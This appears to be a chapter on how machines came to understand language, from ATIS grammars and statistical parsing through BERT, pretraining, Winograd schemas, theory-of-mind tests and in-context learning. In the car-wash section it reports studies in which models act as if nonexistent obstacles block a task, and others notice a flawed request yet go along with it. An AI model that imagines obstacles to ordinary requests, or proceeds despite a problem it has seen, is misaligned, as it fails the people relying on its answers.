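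In ATIS, hand-written grammars were competitive with statistical systems when the subject was narrow and there were enough recorded sentences to correct the grammars against. But after the organisers expanded the database to 46 cities and collected new questions, Ward and Issar found that the error rate of a nearly unchanged Phoenix rose from about 4 percent on the old training material to about 18 percent on the new. They believed that most of the errors came from gaps in the grammar. A statistical program loses accuracy more gradually. The BBN system gave every interpretation a probability, so it could accept an odd one when nothing better was available, whereas a grammar would have rejected the sentence.

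The scoring rules also influenced how often systems guessed. In the February 1992 round, a wrong answer counted as two errors and a refusal to answer as one (Pallett, Dahlgren and colleagues, 1992, *DARPA February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Test Results*). Guessing therefore reduced a system's expected errors only if it was right more than half the time. In 1993 the organisers counted both as one error, so a guess could never score worse than a refusal. As a result, most developers' systems made little use of the "No Answer" response and gave wrong answers where they might have refused.

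### The bitter lesson and its critics

In the 2009 essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira argued that machine learning had done best at speech recognition and translation because examples of both were plentiful, even though these tasks are harder than many others in language processing. People transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes. IBM, for instance, used translations that the Canadian parliament had already produced for itself. Hardly anyone draws parse trees unless a researcher pays for them. The three advised researchers to build on whatever data was plentiful, and argued that simple models with a great deal of data beat elaborate models with less.

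Richard Sutton, a researcher in reinforcement learning, argued more broadly in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that improve with more computing power had eventually beaten methods built on human knowledge of the subject. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He wrote that building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but that progress then stalls. Phoenix fits this description rather well. It had a clear lead in 1993, but someone had to extend its grammar by hand for every new kind of question. Sutton's evidence is a handful of famous successes, however, and he did not count the cases in which more computing power failed to help.

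The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people had built knowledge into the successful systems too. Networks that recognise objects in photographs, for example, are structured to treat a cat in the left corner much like a cat in the right, because their designers knew that position rarely matters. IBM's translation models depended on similar design choices.

Kenneth Church helped lead the turn to statistical methods after his work with Patil on parses. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), he argued that his generation had sensibly taken on the easier problems first, but had then stopped teaching students about the harder ones. In his account, the field swings between data and theory about every twenty years. He worried that students who learned only the current methods would not know the old objections to them, such as Noam Chomsky's point that a model of neighbouring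 words cannot capture dependencies between words that are far apart.

IBM's own examples show that Church was right about what such models could not do. In one pair of sentences, "Il me semble faire signe que oui" corresponds to "It seems to me that he is nodding". "Il" belongs with "he", but the later IBM models linked it to "It" because "he" was too far along the sentence. Church also expected linguistic theory to become important again once the easy gains ran out, but events have supported Sutton instead, because the model that finally handled distant words well learned to do so from text, with no grammar written into it.

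### A fixed list of intents

Before that happened, learned systems had their own bottleneck, the work of annotating training data by hand. By 1993, the ATIS sites had recorded about 20,000 questions, and people had written reference answers for about half of them. For BBN's system, somebody also had to draw a parse tree for each training sentence and label it for both grammar and meaning. IBM's system needed only pairs of English and formal requests, which people without training in linguistics could write. But the results for most versions improved by two or three percentage points when people also marked which words went together in 3,567 of the sentences.

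Labelling a request means working out what the user wanted, so the labellers faced the same ambiguities as the programs. After the February 1992 tests, the organisers had to change the annotations for 125 of the 971 test items. Most of the changes had mundane causes, such as software bugs and transcription errors, but 20 came from disagreements about how to read the question.

This work produced programs that understood questions about air travel. BBN's system could represent a request as one of about half a dozen types, with up to 23 details filled in, such as the origin and the destination. It had no type for a complaint about lost luggage, and better probability estimates would not have added one. Covering a new subject required a new list of types and a new set of labelled sentences.

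The voice assistants and customer-service bots of the 2010s often worked in the same way. Developers listed the possible intents, collected example sentences for each, and trained a classifier to choose among them. Given enough examples, such a classifier assigns both "scrap my meeting with Sam" and "call off my meeting with Sam" to "cancel meeting", even if it has seen neither sentence before. This largely fixes the problem of unforeseen wording, but the system still can't handle tasks nobody programmed, because the classifier can only choose an intent from the list.

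### Moving the learning to unlabelled text

The IBM language model had learned from ordinary English text without labels, because the next word in the text served as the right answer. Researchers gradually extended this method from word order to meaning.

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google introduced word2vec, which gives each word a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. Training adjusts the numbers so that a word's vector helps predict the words around it. Words that people use in similar ways, such as "eat" and "ate", end up with similar vectors. A classifier that uses these vectors and has seen "cancel" in its labelled examples is therefore more likely to handle "scrap" correctly. But each spelling has only one vector, so "pen" has the same vector whether it means a writing tool or a playpen, and word2vec does not resolve the ambiguity in Bar-Hillel's sentence about the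 toy box.

*Attention Is All You Need*, published by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues in 2017, introduced the transformer, a network in which a word's vector depends on the rest of the text. At each layer, the model scores how relevant every other word is to the current one, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to mix information from the other words into the current word's vector. In "The box was in the pen", the vector for "pen" can take in information from "box". The model can draw on a word thirty places away as easily as an adjacent one, which deals with the difficulty over "Il" and "he". It can also process all the words in a training sentence at once, so developers could train on far more text. However, Vaswani and colleagues first used the transformer for translation, and trained it on millions of paired sentences, much as IBM had done.

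In 2018, Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google released BERT, a transformer trained on unlabelled text. They took about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia, hid 15 percent of the words or word pieces, and trained the model mainly to fill them in from the context on both sides. To apply BERT to a task, a developer added a small output layer and continued training on labelled examples. BERT set records on eleven language tasks. One of them, judging whether one sentence follows from another, had only about 2,500 labelled training examples. The larger version of BERT got about 70 percent right on this task, compared with about 62 percent for the best earlier system.

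Models now did most of their learning before anyone supplied labels. But each task still needed its own labelled examples and its own trained copy of the model, a requirement that GPT-3 would loosen in 2020 by taking its task from the prompt. A copy of BERT trained to sort requests into a list of intents could still choose only from that list. In 2019 Stefan Larson and colleagues tested several classifiers, including BERT, on requests covering 150 intents and on others that fitted none of them. The classifiers did well on requests that matched a listed intent but struggled to recognise those that didn't.

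## What pretraining on text teaches a model about the world and about speakers

Like IBM's language model, GPT-3 and later models learn by predicting the next word of ordinary text, but they can use thousands of preceding words instead of one or two. With that much context, almost anything a human reader would know about the subject can improve the prediction.

### How training scores a prediction

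Developers first split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a text of N tokens is the average negative log probability of the tokens that did come next:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and the sum covers every position. With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, in small steps that lower the loss.

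Suppose the training text contains this reading exercise: "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too large. What was too large? The trophy." After the first "too", "expensive" or "late" would also be grammatical. A model that links fitting to size can put most of its probability on "large", "big", "small" and a few similar words, which lowers its loss.

The final word of the exercise is harder to predict. Suppose the exercise also appears elsewhere with "small" in place of "large" and "suitcase" as the answer. A model that treats the two versions alike gives "trophy" the same probability p in both, which leaves at most 1 − p for "suitcase". Its average loss over the two answers is then at least −½(log p + log(1 − p)), which has a minimum of about 0.69 when p is 0.5. Knowing how often trophies and suitcases appear in print doesn't lower this minimum. A model that represents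 how an object's size relates to its container's size, and gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 each time, has a loss of about 0.05.

One prediction exercise has almost no effect on a loss averaged over hundreds of billions of words. But the same relation between sizes helps predict sentences about sofas and doorways, toy boxes and playpens, or files that are too big for a disk. A model with a limited number of weights does better with one representation for all of these than with a separate one for each. Large enough quantities of ordinary text turned out to contain the data on everyday objects that nobody had in Feigenbaum's day.

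### Learning about the people who wrote the text

People wrote most of the training text, and they had reasons for writing it. The text includes requests and what followed them, such as a customer's complaint and the shop's reply. If an email thread contains "Cancel my meeting with Sam and let everyone know", the next message may begin "Hi all, tomorrow's project meeting is off". A model that infers which meeting and which people the writer meant will predict that message better than one that doesn't.

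One can break down the probability of the next word by what the writer might want:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | intent, text) × P(intent | text)

The sum runs over the possible intents. The last factor is the probability of an intent given the words and the context, which Bayes' rule gave in the example of the two Sams. A model doesn't have to calculate this probability as a separate step, and nobody labels the intents in the training text. But a model whose predictions reflect the likely intent will have a lower loss.

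Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that language models sometimes infer rough, partial versions of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these affect what the models write next. He illustrated the idea with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest asserted everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article listed ten statements by one unnamed author. Because the authors differed in what they asserted, a model could predict the next statement well only by inferring what kind of author was writing.

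Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state partway through a new article. When he started the network in the average state for the first type of author, it wrote articles that fitted that author's beliefs 89 percent of the time.

He also collected evidence from more realistic text. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One number in its internal state predicted whether a review was favourable with 92 percent accuracy, and fixing that number at its highest or lowest value made the network write praise or complaints. In 2021 Belinda Li and colleagues studied models trained on laboratory instructions and text adventure games. They could read the condition of objects from the models'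 internal states with up to 97 percent accuracy, even where the text only implied it. When they edited a model's representation of a full beaker so that the beaker was empty, the model never wrote an instruction to pour it out.

These are narrow results, as Andreas acknowledged, and the models of the time often contradicted the text they were continuing. Given "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died", a version of GPT-3 wrote that the mother had always made it for the narrator in childhood.

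A model that predicts what people write also predicts their mistakes. TruthfulQA is a set of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt (the text the model has to continue), one model answered about 38 percent of the questions truthfully. Larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones. When the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully, the share of truthful answers rose to 58 percent. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, it fell below 20 percent. None of the prompts contained the answers, so the differences came from what the prompts implied about the writer.

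The party game Wavelength tests more directly whether a model can infer what someone means. One player sees a target between 0 and 100 on a scale such as hot to cold and gives a clue, and another player guesses the number. For one target towards the cold end, the clue was "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) compared language models with 40 human guessers on each of 100 clues. The largest models came close to human accuracy, though their guesses varied less than people's. Adding an explicit Rational Speech Act calculation of why a speaker would choose a clue did not significantly improve the models' accuracy, so they may already have been taking this into account. However, all the open models had also been instruction-tuned, so pretraining may not fully explain their performance.

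### Facts in the weights

A model also learns particular facts in pretraining. In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues gave BERT sentences such as "Dante was born in Florence" with the last word hidden. Without further training, BERT correctly filled in about a third of the facts in their largest collection. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues traced such facts to particular layers of a model and, by changing the model's weights, made it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Researchers need experiments to find a fact in a language model, whereas Cyc's staff could find a faulty axiom by reading it.

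### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed an exam made of sentences like Winograd's pair about the councilmen. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts its history. The two sentences in a Winograd schema differ in one or two words, and that difference changes what a pronoun refers to. Levesque's first example was the trophy and the suitcase. The exam uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so any clue apart from the changed word will mislead as often as it helps, and a program that guesses should score 50 percent.

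Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve by counting how often words appear together. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" doesn't qualify, because "fast" often appears near "racecar".

Researchers held the exam as a contest only once, in 2016, using 60 pronoun problems from published text. Most of the six entrants had given their programs only the knowledge that the published examples required, and those programs did no better than chance on new problems. A later reasoning program solved 84.2 percent of schemas when people prepared the sentences and background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when a parser processed the sentences. The knowledge acquisition bottleneck had reappeared, even though the test had fewer than 300 sentences.

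Language models then went from a little above chance to nearly human scores in about two years. Except for the contest, these scores are for the standard set of 273 sentences:

| Year | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best entrant in the contest | 58% |
| 2018 | Rule-based program that searched for relevant knowledge | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Purpose-built language models | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
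| 2019 | RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, after practice on similar problems | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 88.3% |

People usually score between 90 and 96 percent on this and similar collections.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 had no special training on pronoun problems, so their scores are better evidence about pretraining than those of RoBERTa, which was also trained on WinoGrande, a collection of tens of thousands of similar problems. A common way to test models without such training is to replace the pronoun with each candidate in turn and see which version makes the rest of the sentence more probable.

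Two of Kocijan's co-authors, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped to develop the challenge. The group concluded that programs had defeated it without showing that they had common sense. The designers had wrongly assumed that a program would need common sense, as people do, to work out what "they" refers to. A model trained to resolve pronouns might use the fact that small things fit into large ones only for that task. This worry is reasonable for RoBERTa but applies less to GPT-3, which learned from text of all kinds.

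### Shortcuts and leaked answers

Some schemas broke Levesque's rules because word associations give away the answer. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees. Researchers found 37 sentences like this among the 273. These sentences can't account for GPT-3's score, because even if it got all 37 right, it must also have got about 204 of the other 236 right, or 86 percent.

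Leaked test items are a bigger problem. RedPajama, a public collection of training text, contains 58 percent of the schemas, and the Pile, another such collection, contains about 30 percent. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) rewrote 100 of the original sentences so that the word to be filled in came last. The accuracy of Llama 2 70B, an open model Meta released in 2023, fell from 88 percent to 66 percent, and several smaller models fell almost to chance. Rewriting 100 WinoGrande problems whose answers had never been public in the same way lowered Llama 2 70B's accuracy from 79 percent to 70 percent.

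The larger fall on the leaked sentences suggests that memorisation had inflated those scores. But accuracy also fell on problems whose answers had not leaked, so memorisation isn't the whole explanation. An earlier Llama model did not do significantly better on the 22 WinoGrande problems that Gevers and colleagues found in its training text. Some of the fall may have come from the scoring method, which the rewriting changed from scoring the words after the blank to scoring the word that filled it.

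### What people leave unsaid

Lenat's doubt about learning from text raises a different problem. If people seldom write that you have to be awake to eat, a model may never learn it. In 2013 Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this "reporting bias", and pointed out that people write "murdered" far more often than "exhaled", although everybody exhales all day.

People who leave a fact out still write as though it were true. A story may never say that people have to be awake to eat, but its characters wake up before they have breakfast, and a man who falls asleep at the table stops eating. A model that predicts he will ask for more soup will usually have a higher loss than one that doesn't. Pretraining therefore doesn't require anyone to notice such assumptions one by one, as Cyc's staff had to.

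A question that spread on social media in February 2026 is a good test of this reply. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? The car has to be there too, but hardly anyone has ever needed to write that down. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Says Walk* that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, and that only five of 53 models in a follow-up test answered correctly every time.

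Li and colleagues then asked seven open models the question with the car wash at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. In all seven, the preference for walking faded with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car shifted the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount. In the six models that gave the wrong answer at short range, this shift was too small to change the answer until the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away. In these models, a short distance can outweigh the need for the car, whereas a hand-written rule that the car must be at the car wash would have settled the question at any distance.

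A correct answer can also come from caution, since a model that always recommends driving will get the car wash right. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit, such as changing "couch" to "lamp", removes a hidden obstacle and reverses the best choice. The best five of the ten models tested missed a real obstacle at most 4 percent of the time. But all ten chose as if there were an obstacle in 12 to 39 percent of the trials without one, compared with 10 percent for people. Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored nearly perfectly on the scenarios with obstacles alone, but it chose as if there were an obstacle in 18 percent of the trials without one.

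*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models lack this kind of knowledge or fail to use it. The researchers assembled 1,145 requests in which figures and procedures distract from an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and refused to proceed in 54.8 percent of cases, and the worst did so in 8.8 percent. The researchers selected requests that made a strong model fail, so these results don't show how often models make such errors in everyday use.

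Wu and colleagues examined answers in which a model had noticed the problem with a request but gone along with it anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 44 percent of cases. When the researchers asked these models about the underlying fact without the distracting task, the models could often supply it. This shows that a model can learn an unstated fact from text and still not act on it. It doesn't show how often models lack the fact altogether, since a model that noticed the problem would be expected to know it.

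Strong associations between words can also lead a model to neglect a small word that changes a sentence's meaning. Communications of the ACM's *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better* describes an experiment by James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen, who compared sentences such as "few squirrels gather nuts" and "few squirrels gather nails". Models of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 generation had trouble predicting plausible endings after "few", and the larger ones did worse. Michaelov thinks that larger models are better at learning that squirrels go with nuts, which is the wrong cue here. Training also does little to correct this, because the loss is averaged over all text and "few" is relatively uncommon. On some, but not all, of the other tasks where larger models did worse, still larger ones improved again.

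### What other people know

To infer intent, a model also has to keep track of what the user knows. Someone who asks for directions to a meeting that a colleague has just cancelled presumably doesn't know it's off. Psychologists test this ability in children with false-belief stories. In one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to predict where Sally will look based on where Sally believes the marble is.

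Michal Kosinski tested models on 40 stories of this kind, newly written so that the models could not rely on memorised ones. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Tomer Ullman made small changes to such stories. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", but the bag is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 solved many of the original stories but failed the altered versions.

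Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models, including many base models, on 192 passages in which a character was either present or absent when somebody moved an object. Only 14 were reliably sensitive to the difference. The best model reached 74.5 percent accuracy and the average was 56.4 percent, compared with about 82.7 percent for people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. Instruction tuning made no significant difference, so whatever ability these models had probably came mainly from pretraining.

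Larger models that write out their reasoning before answering do much better. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini were nearly perfect on the classic stories and got most of a new set of altered ones right. Nearly all the models failed two types of altered story. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude predicted that Adu would look on the chest, which the researchers marked wrong, presumably because nothing hides the flower. A person might well give the same answer, and there were only two questions of each type, so I would not conclude much from these failures.

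Claude did less well with its reasoning switched off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself, but Claude answered that he believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself, which suggests it could work out the answer but didn't do so reliably.

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined whether a model could pass these tests just by remembering the story of Sally and Anne. They studied the attention heads of Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one word to another. One group of heads responded when a character's belief no longer matched the world, and a later group retrieved the answer. The first group was largely the same when the story was about an out-of-date photograph, and even when the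 text was Python code in which one variable kept an old value.

Sahin and colleagues then took the signal that these heads produced for photographs and added it while the model read stories about beliefs. It changed the answers about as much as the signal from belief stories did, although transfer in other directions was weaker. The model therefore had a general way of handling records that have gone out of date, rather than only repeating a familiar story. This helps to predict many kinds of text, but it doesn't make a model reliable. In an earlier test that the paper cites, GPT-4o got only 9 percent right on stories selected to make it fail.

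### Which of the old failures pretraining removes

Trained classifiers could largely handle unforeseen wording for the intents on their lists, and pretraining extends this ability to almost any subject. Pretrained models also resolve most ambiguities that depend on world knowledge, including those about the councilmen and the pen, though a strong association can still override a fact the model has learned. Pretraining also supplies much of the knowledge a listener needs to infer "I'm not coming" from "I have to work".

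Pretraining alone does not enable a model to handle tasks nobody programmed. A base model continues text, so it may follow one request with another instead of carrying it out. It also can't learn from general text which Sam this user is meeting on Thursday. And pretraining doesn't give a model anything like SHRDLU's check for unknown words, because some next word is always the most probable. Even if the two Sams are equally likely, the model can still name one of them.

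## Learning the task from the prompt

A base model only continues text, but a user can write text whose most likely continuation is the answer they want. After "English: cheese. French: fromage. English: thank you. French:", the most likely next word is "merci". The user has set a translation task without anyone having to write a translation function or label sentences for it. This ability to pick up a task from a description or examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning.

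### What GPT-3 could do

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They tested it with three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, usually between 10 and 100. They also trained seven smaller models on the same amount of text to see how much size mattered. These are the average scores of three of the eight models on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks:

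| Prompt | 125 million weights | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 40.6 | 54.4 | 58.2 |
| One example | 54.4 | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| 32 examples per task | 50.2 | 66.9 | 73.2 |

Going from no examples to 32 raised the smallest model's score by 9.6 points and the largest model's by 15. The first example helped both models, but the other 31 lowered the smallest model's score by about four points and raised the largest model's by about four.

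On the official test, GPT-3 scored 71.8 using 256 examples in total. A large version of BERT trained on about 125,000 examples scored 69.0, and the best specially trained system scored 89.0. In 2020, stating a task in the prompt was convenient but not yet the most accurate option.

Sometimes the examples mainly showed GPT-3 what the tester wanted. In the LAMBADA test, a model reads a passage and has to supply its last word. Nothing in the passage indicates that it should end there, so a language model gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. When Brown and colleagues first showed GPT-3 several fill-in-the-blank examples, its accuracy rose from 76.2 to 86.4 percent. A single example lowered it to 72.5 percent, and the smallest model lost almost 20 points with the fill-in-the-blank format. Similarly, when GPT-3 was given only the proposed first sentence of a news article,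 it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies. Putting three earlier articles in the prompt fixed this.

Other examples seemed to teach the model something new. In one task, GPT-3 had to recover a word such as "succession" from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It got 8 percent right with no examples, 45 percent with one and 67 percent with a hundred, while the next largest model got 27 percent with a hundred. Few people write words this way, so Brown and colleagues thought the model was learning this task from the prompt. They left open whether it generally learned tasks or recognised ones it had met in training. However many examples it saw, it could not spell words backwards or do better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

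### Inference over tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that the model recognises tasks. To predict the next sentence of a document, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading. A biography, for instance, tends to go from a person's name to their nationality and then their occupation. If a prompt lists names and nationalities, the same kind of inference tells the model what to write after the next name:

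P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The sum runs over the tasks the model knows. This is the earlier formula for predicting a writer's next word, with the task in place of the intent. If the examples are independent, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each task, as in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026):

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(y₁ | x₁, task) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, task)

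Here each x is an input, such as a name, and each y is the output beside it.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities to only two possible tasks, giving a person's nationality and giving their first language, and starts with 60 percent on nationality. The prompt contains "Albert Einstein: German" and "Mahatma Gandhi: Indian", and ends with "Frida Kahlo:". The user wants "Mexican", but "Spanish" would be right if the task were to give the person's first language.

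"German" fits both tasks. It fits languages slightly better, because someone listing nationalities might have put "Swiss" or "American" for Einstein. Say its probability is 0.6 under nationality and 0.9 under language. "Indian" has a probability of 0.9 under nationality and only 0.01 under language, since Gandhi's first language was Gujarati. If the model would write "Mexican" with probability 0.95 when giving nationalities and 0.01 when giving languages, the results are:

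| Examples read | P(nationality) | P(language) | P("Mexican") |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Einstein | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Einstein and Gandhi | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

The first example makes the right answer less likely, which is one way a single example can do harm. The second example leaves little doubt about what the task is.

Real prompts differ from training text. For example, a biography rarely moves from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved, for a simplified kind of text, that a model can still infer the task if each example carries enough information about it to outweigh this difference. They also trained small networks on artificial documents, each with a hidden topic that shaped its word order. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, an ability that depended on the hidden topics. The theory doesn't explain why larger networks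 learned better from examples even when they predicted the training text no better than smaller ones.

The proof also assumes that the task was among those in the training text. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) points out that this kind of inference cannot select a task that training gave zero probability. However, a model working as an agent may be able to build such a task from parts it knows. Perhaps no document describes moving a meeting to a day that suits both Sams, but plenty of text shows people comparing calendars, choosing a date and writing to the people invited.

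### Copying a pattern from earlier in the prompt

The Bayesian account describes what a model might be computing when it learns a task from the prompt. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of the transformer responsible for this learning. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, they proposed that much of it comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

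Suppose an email mentions "Priya Raman" and a later sentence begins with "Priya". Treating each name as one token, the model can predict the surname as follows:

1. A head in an early layer copies information from each token to the one after it. The vector for "Raman" now records that "Priya" came just before.
2. At the second "Priya", an induction head in a later layer looks for a token that came just after an earlier "Priya". It finds "Raman".
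3. The induction head copies what it found, which raises the probability that "Raman" comes next.

This works even if the model has never seen the name before. It also works on random strings of tokens, which Olsson and colleagues used to identify the heads. They suggested that similar heads in larger models match items that are similar but not identical, so a new English word can lead the model back to earlier English words and the translations that followed them.

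"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined 34 transformers during training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed early, at about the time the model suddenly became much better at using earlier text. When the researchers changed the design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Switching off the heads in small models removed much of the ability to use earlier text. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational. The paper measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is not the same as doing a new task from a few examples.

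Later experiments confirmed part of the proposal. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance on artificial sequences when researchers switched off their induction heads. The performance of a model with 3 billion weights dropped sharply but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

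Besides heads that copy, models have heads that produce a function vector, a set of numbers that represents the task the examples have in common. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that these heads are distinct from induction heads, though correlated with them. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) similarly separates a kind of induction head from a "task recognition head". It suggests that early layers gather evidence from the examples, the model pools this evidence into a vector for the task, and later layers use the vector to process the new input. Such a circuit could carry out the inference Xie and colleagues described, so the two accounts are compatible.

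### Wrong labels and reversed labels

If a prompt only selects a task the model already knows, the examples may not need to be correct. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. The right answers in the examples were replaced with random ones, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". Across six models, each used in two ways, performance generally fell by zero to five percentage points. The models still did much better than with no examples.

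Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points for several of the models. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers to choose from.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels instead, so that every positive review was labeled "negative" and every negative one "positive". A model that follows these labels should get nearly every answer wrong when scored against the original ones. Small models mostly kept to the ordinary meanings. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent, so it usually followed the reversed labels. That model had further training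 after pretraining, so size may not be the only reason. But the accuracy of a version of Google's PaLM with only pretraining also fell, to as low as 31 percent.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The original GPT-3 models, which Min and colleagues had included, fell no lower than chance in the later tests. Random and reversed labels also provide different evidence. If half of the labels are right by chance, "label the sentiment" and "label the opposite" explain the examples equally well, so the model's prior still favours the ordinary task. When every label is reversed, each example is evidence for the opposite task. If a task produces its expected label 95 percent of the time, each reversed example multiplies the odds for the opposite task by 19, and five of them outweigh prior odds of a million to one against it. The large models, but not the small ones, behaved roughly as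 this calculation predicts.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", and large models did almost as well as before. They could have recognised a sentiment task and learned only which word stood for which sentiment. But large enough models could also learn to sort lists of numbers into "foo" and "bar" by an arbitrary rule. They could not have guessed that rule from a familiar label or subject, so this result is better evidence that models can learn a task from the prompt. Models seem to use the prompt both to learn new tasks and to select what they already know, and small models depend more on selecting.

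Instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning from examples in the prompt what arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" meant, but worse at accepting reversed meanings for ordinary words. Even when every label in the examples was reversed, the instruction-tuned versions' accuracy, measured against the original labels, did not fall below chance, as it would have if they had consistently followed the examples. This matters to anyone who uses a word in an unusual way, such as a sales team that calls the deals it lost "closed".

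### How much an instruction is worth

Most users describe what they want without giving examples. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) treat a description as a prior over tasks and measure how many examples it can replace. In their test, a model sees a few numbers that vary around an unknown average, with a standard deviation of 60, and has to predict the next one. The prompt may also specify that the average was drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 510 and a standard deviation of 10.

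That sentence is as precise as 36 examples (60² ÷ 10²). If the prompt also contains four numbers that average 550, the best prediction is (36 × 510 + 4 × 550) ÷ 40 = 514. When models answered without reasoning first, none of the five tested got a third of the description's full value. With reasoning, four of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol, came close to the best possible predictions.

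Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same pattern when models had to update their beliefs several times, in Twenty Questions and in a made-up protein laboratory. The models' stated probabilities soon diverged from Bayes' rule without reasoning, but with it, Gemma 4 31B matched an ideal Bayesian agent in the simpler version of the laboratory. In the harder version, which had no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to write and run code to do well.

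These tests require models to calculate with explicit probabilities, but Xie and colleagues never claimed that models do this. Changing the order of the examples tests implicit inference more directly. The formula for independent examples gives the same result in any order because it multiplies. But Filbry and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which order changed models' predictions and models weighted evidence by its position in the prompt. Bayesian inference therefore approximates in-context learning well but does not describe it exactly.

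### Facts about this user

The prompt can also supply facts about the user that are too private or too recent for any training to include. For example, the application can put the user's calendar in the prompt:

```
Thu 10:00  Project review   Sam Okoro, Lena, Tariq
18 Jan     Family dinner    Sam (cousin)
```

The model now has enough information to interpret "Cancel my meeting with Sam and let everyone know". The calendar shows that the cousin's entry is a dinner and suggests that "everyone" means Lena and Tariq as well as Sam Okoro. An earlier message such as "The project review clashes with my flight" would make the intent clearer. The model can use these details immediately because it can copy and combine names it has never seen before.

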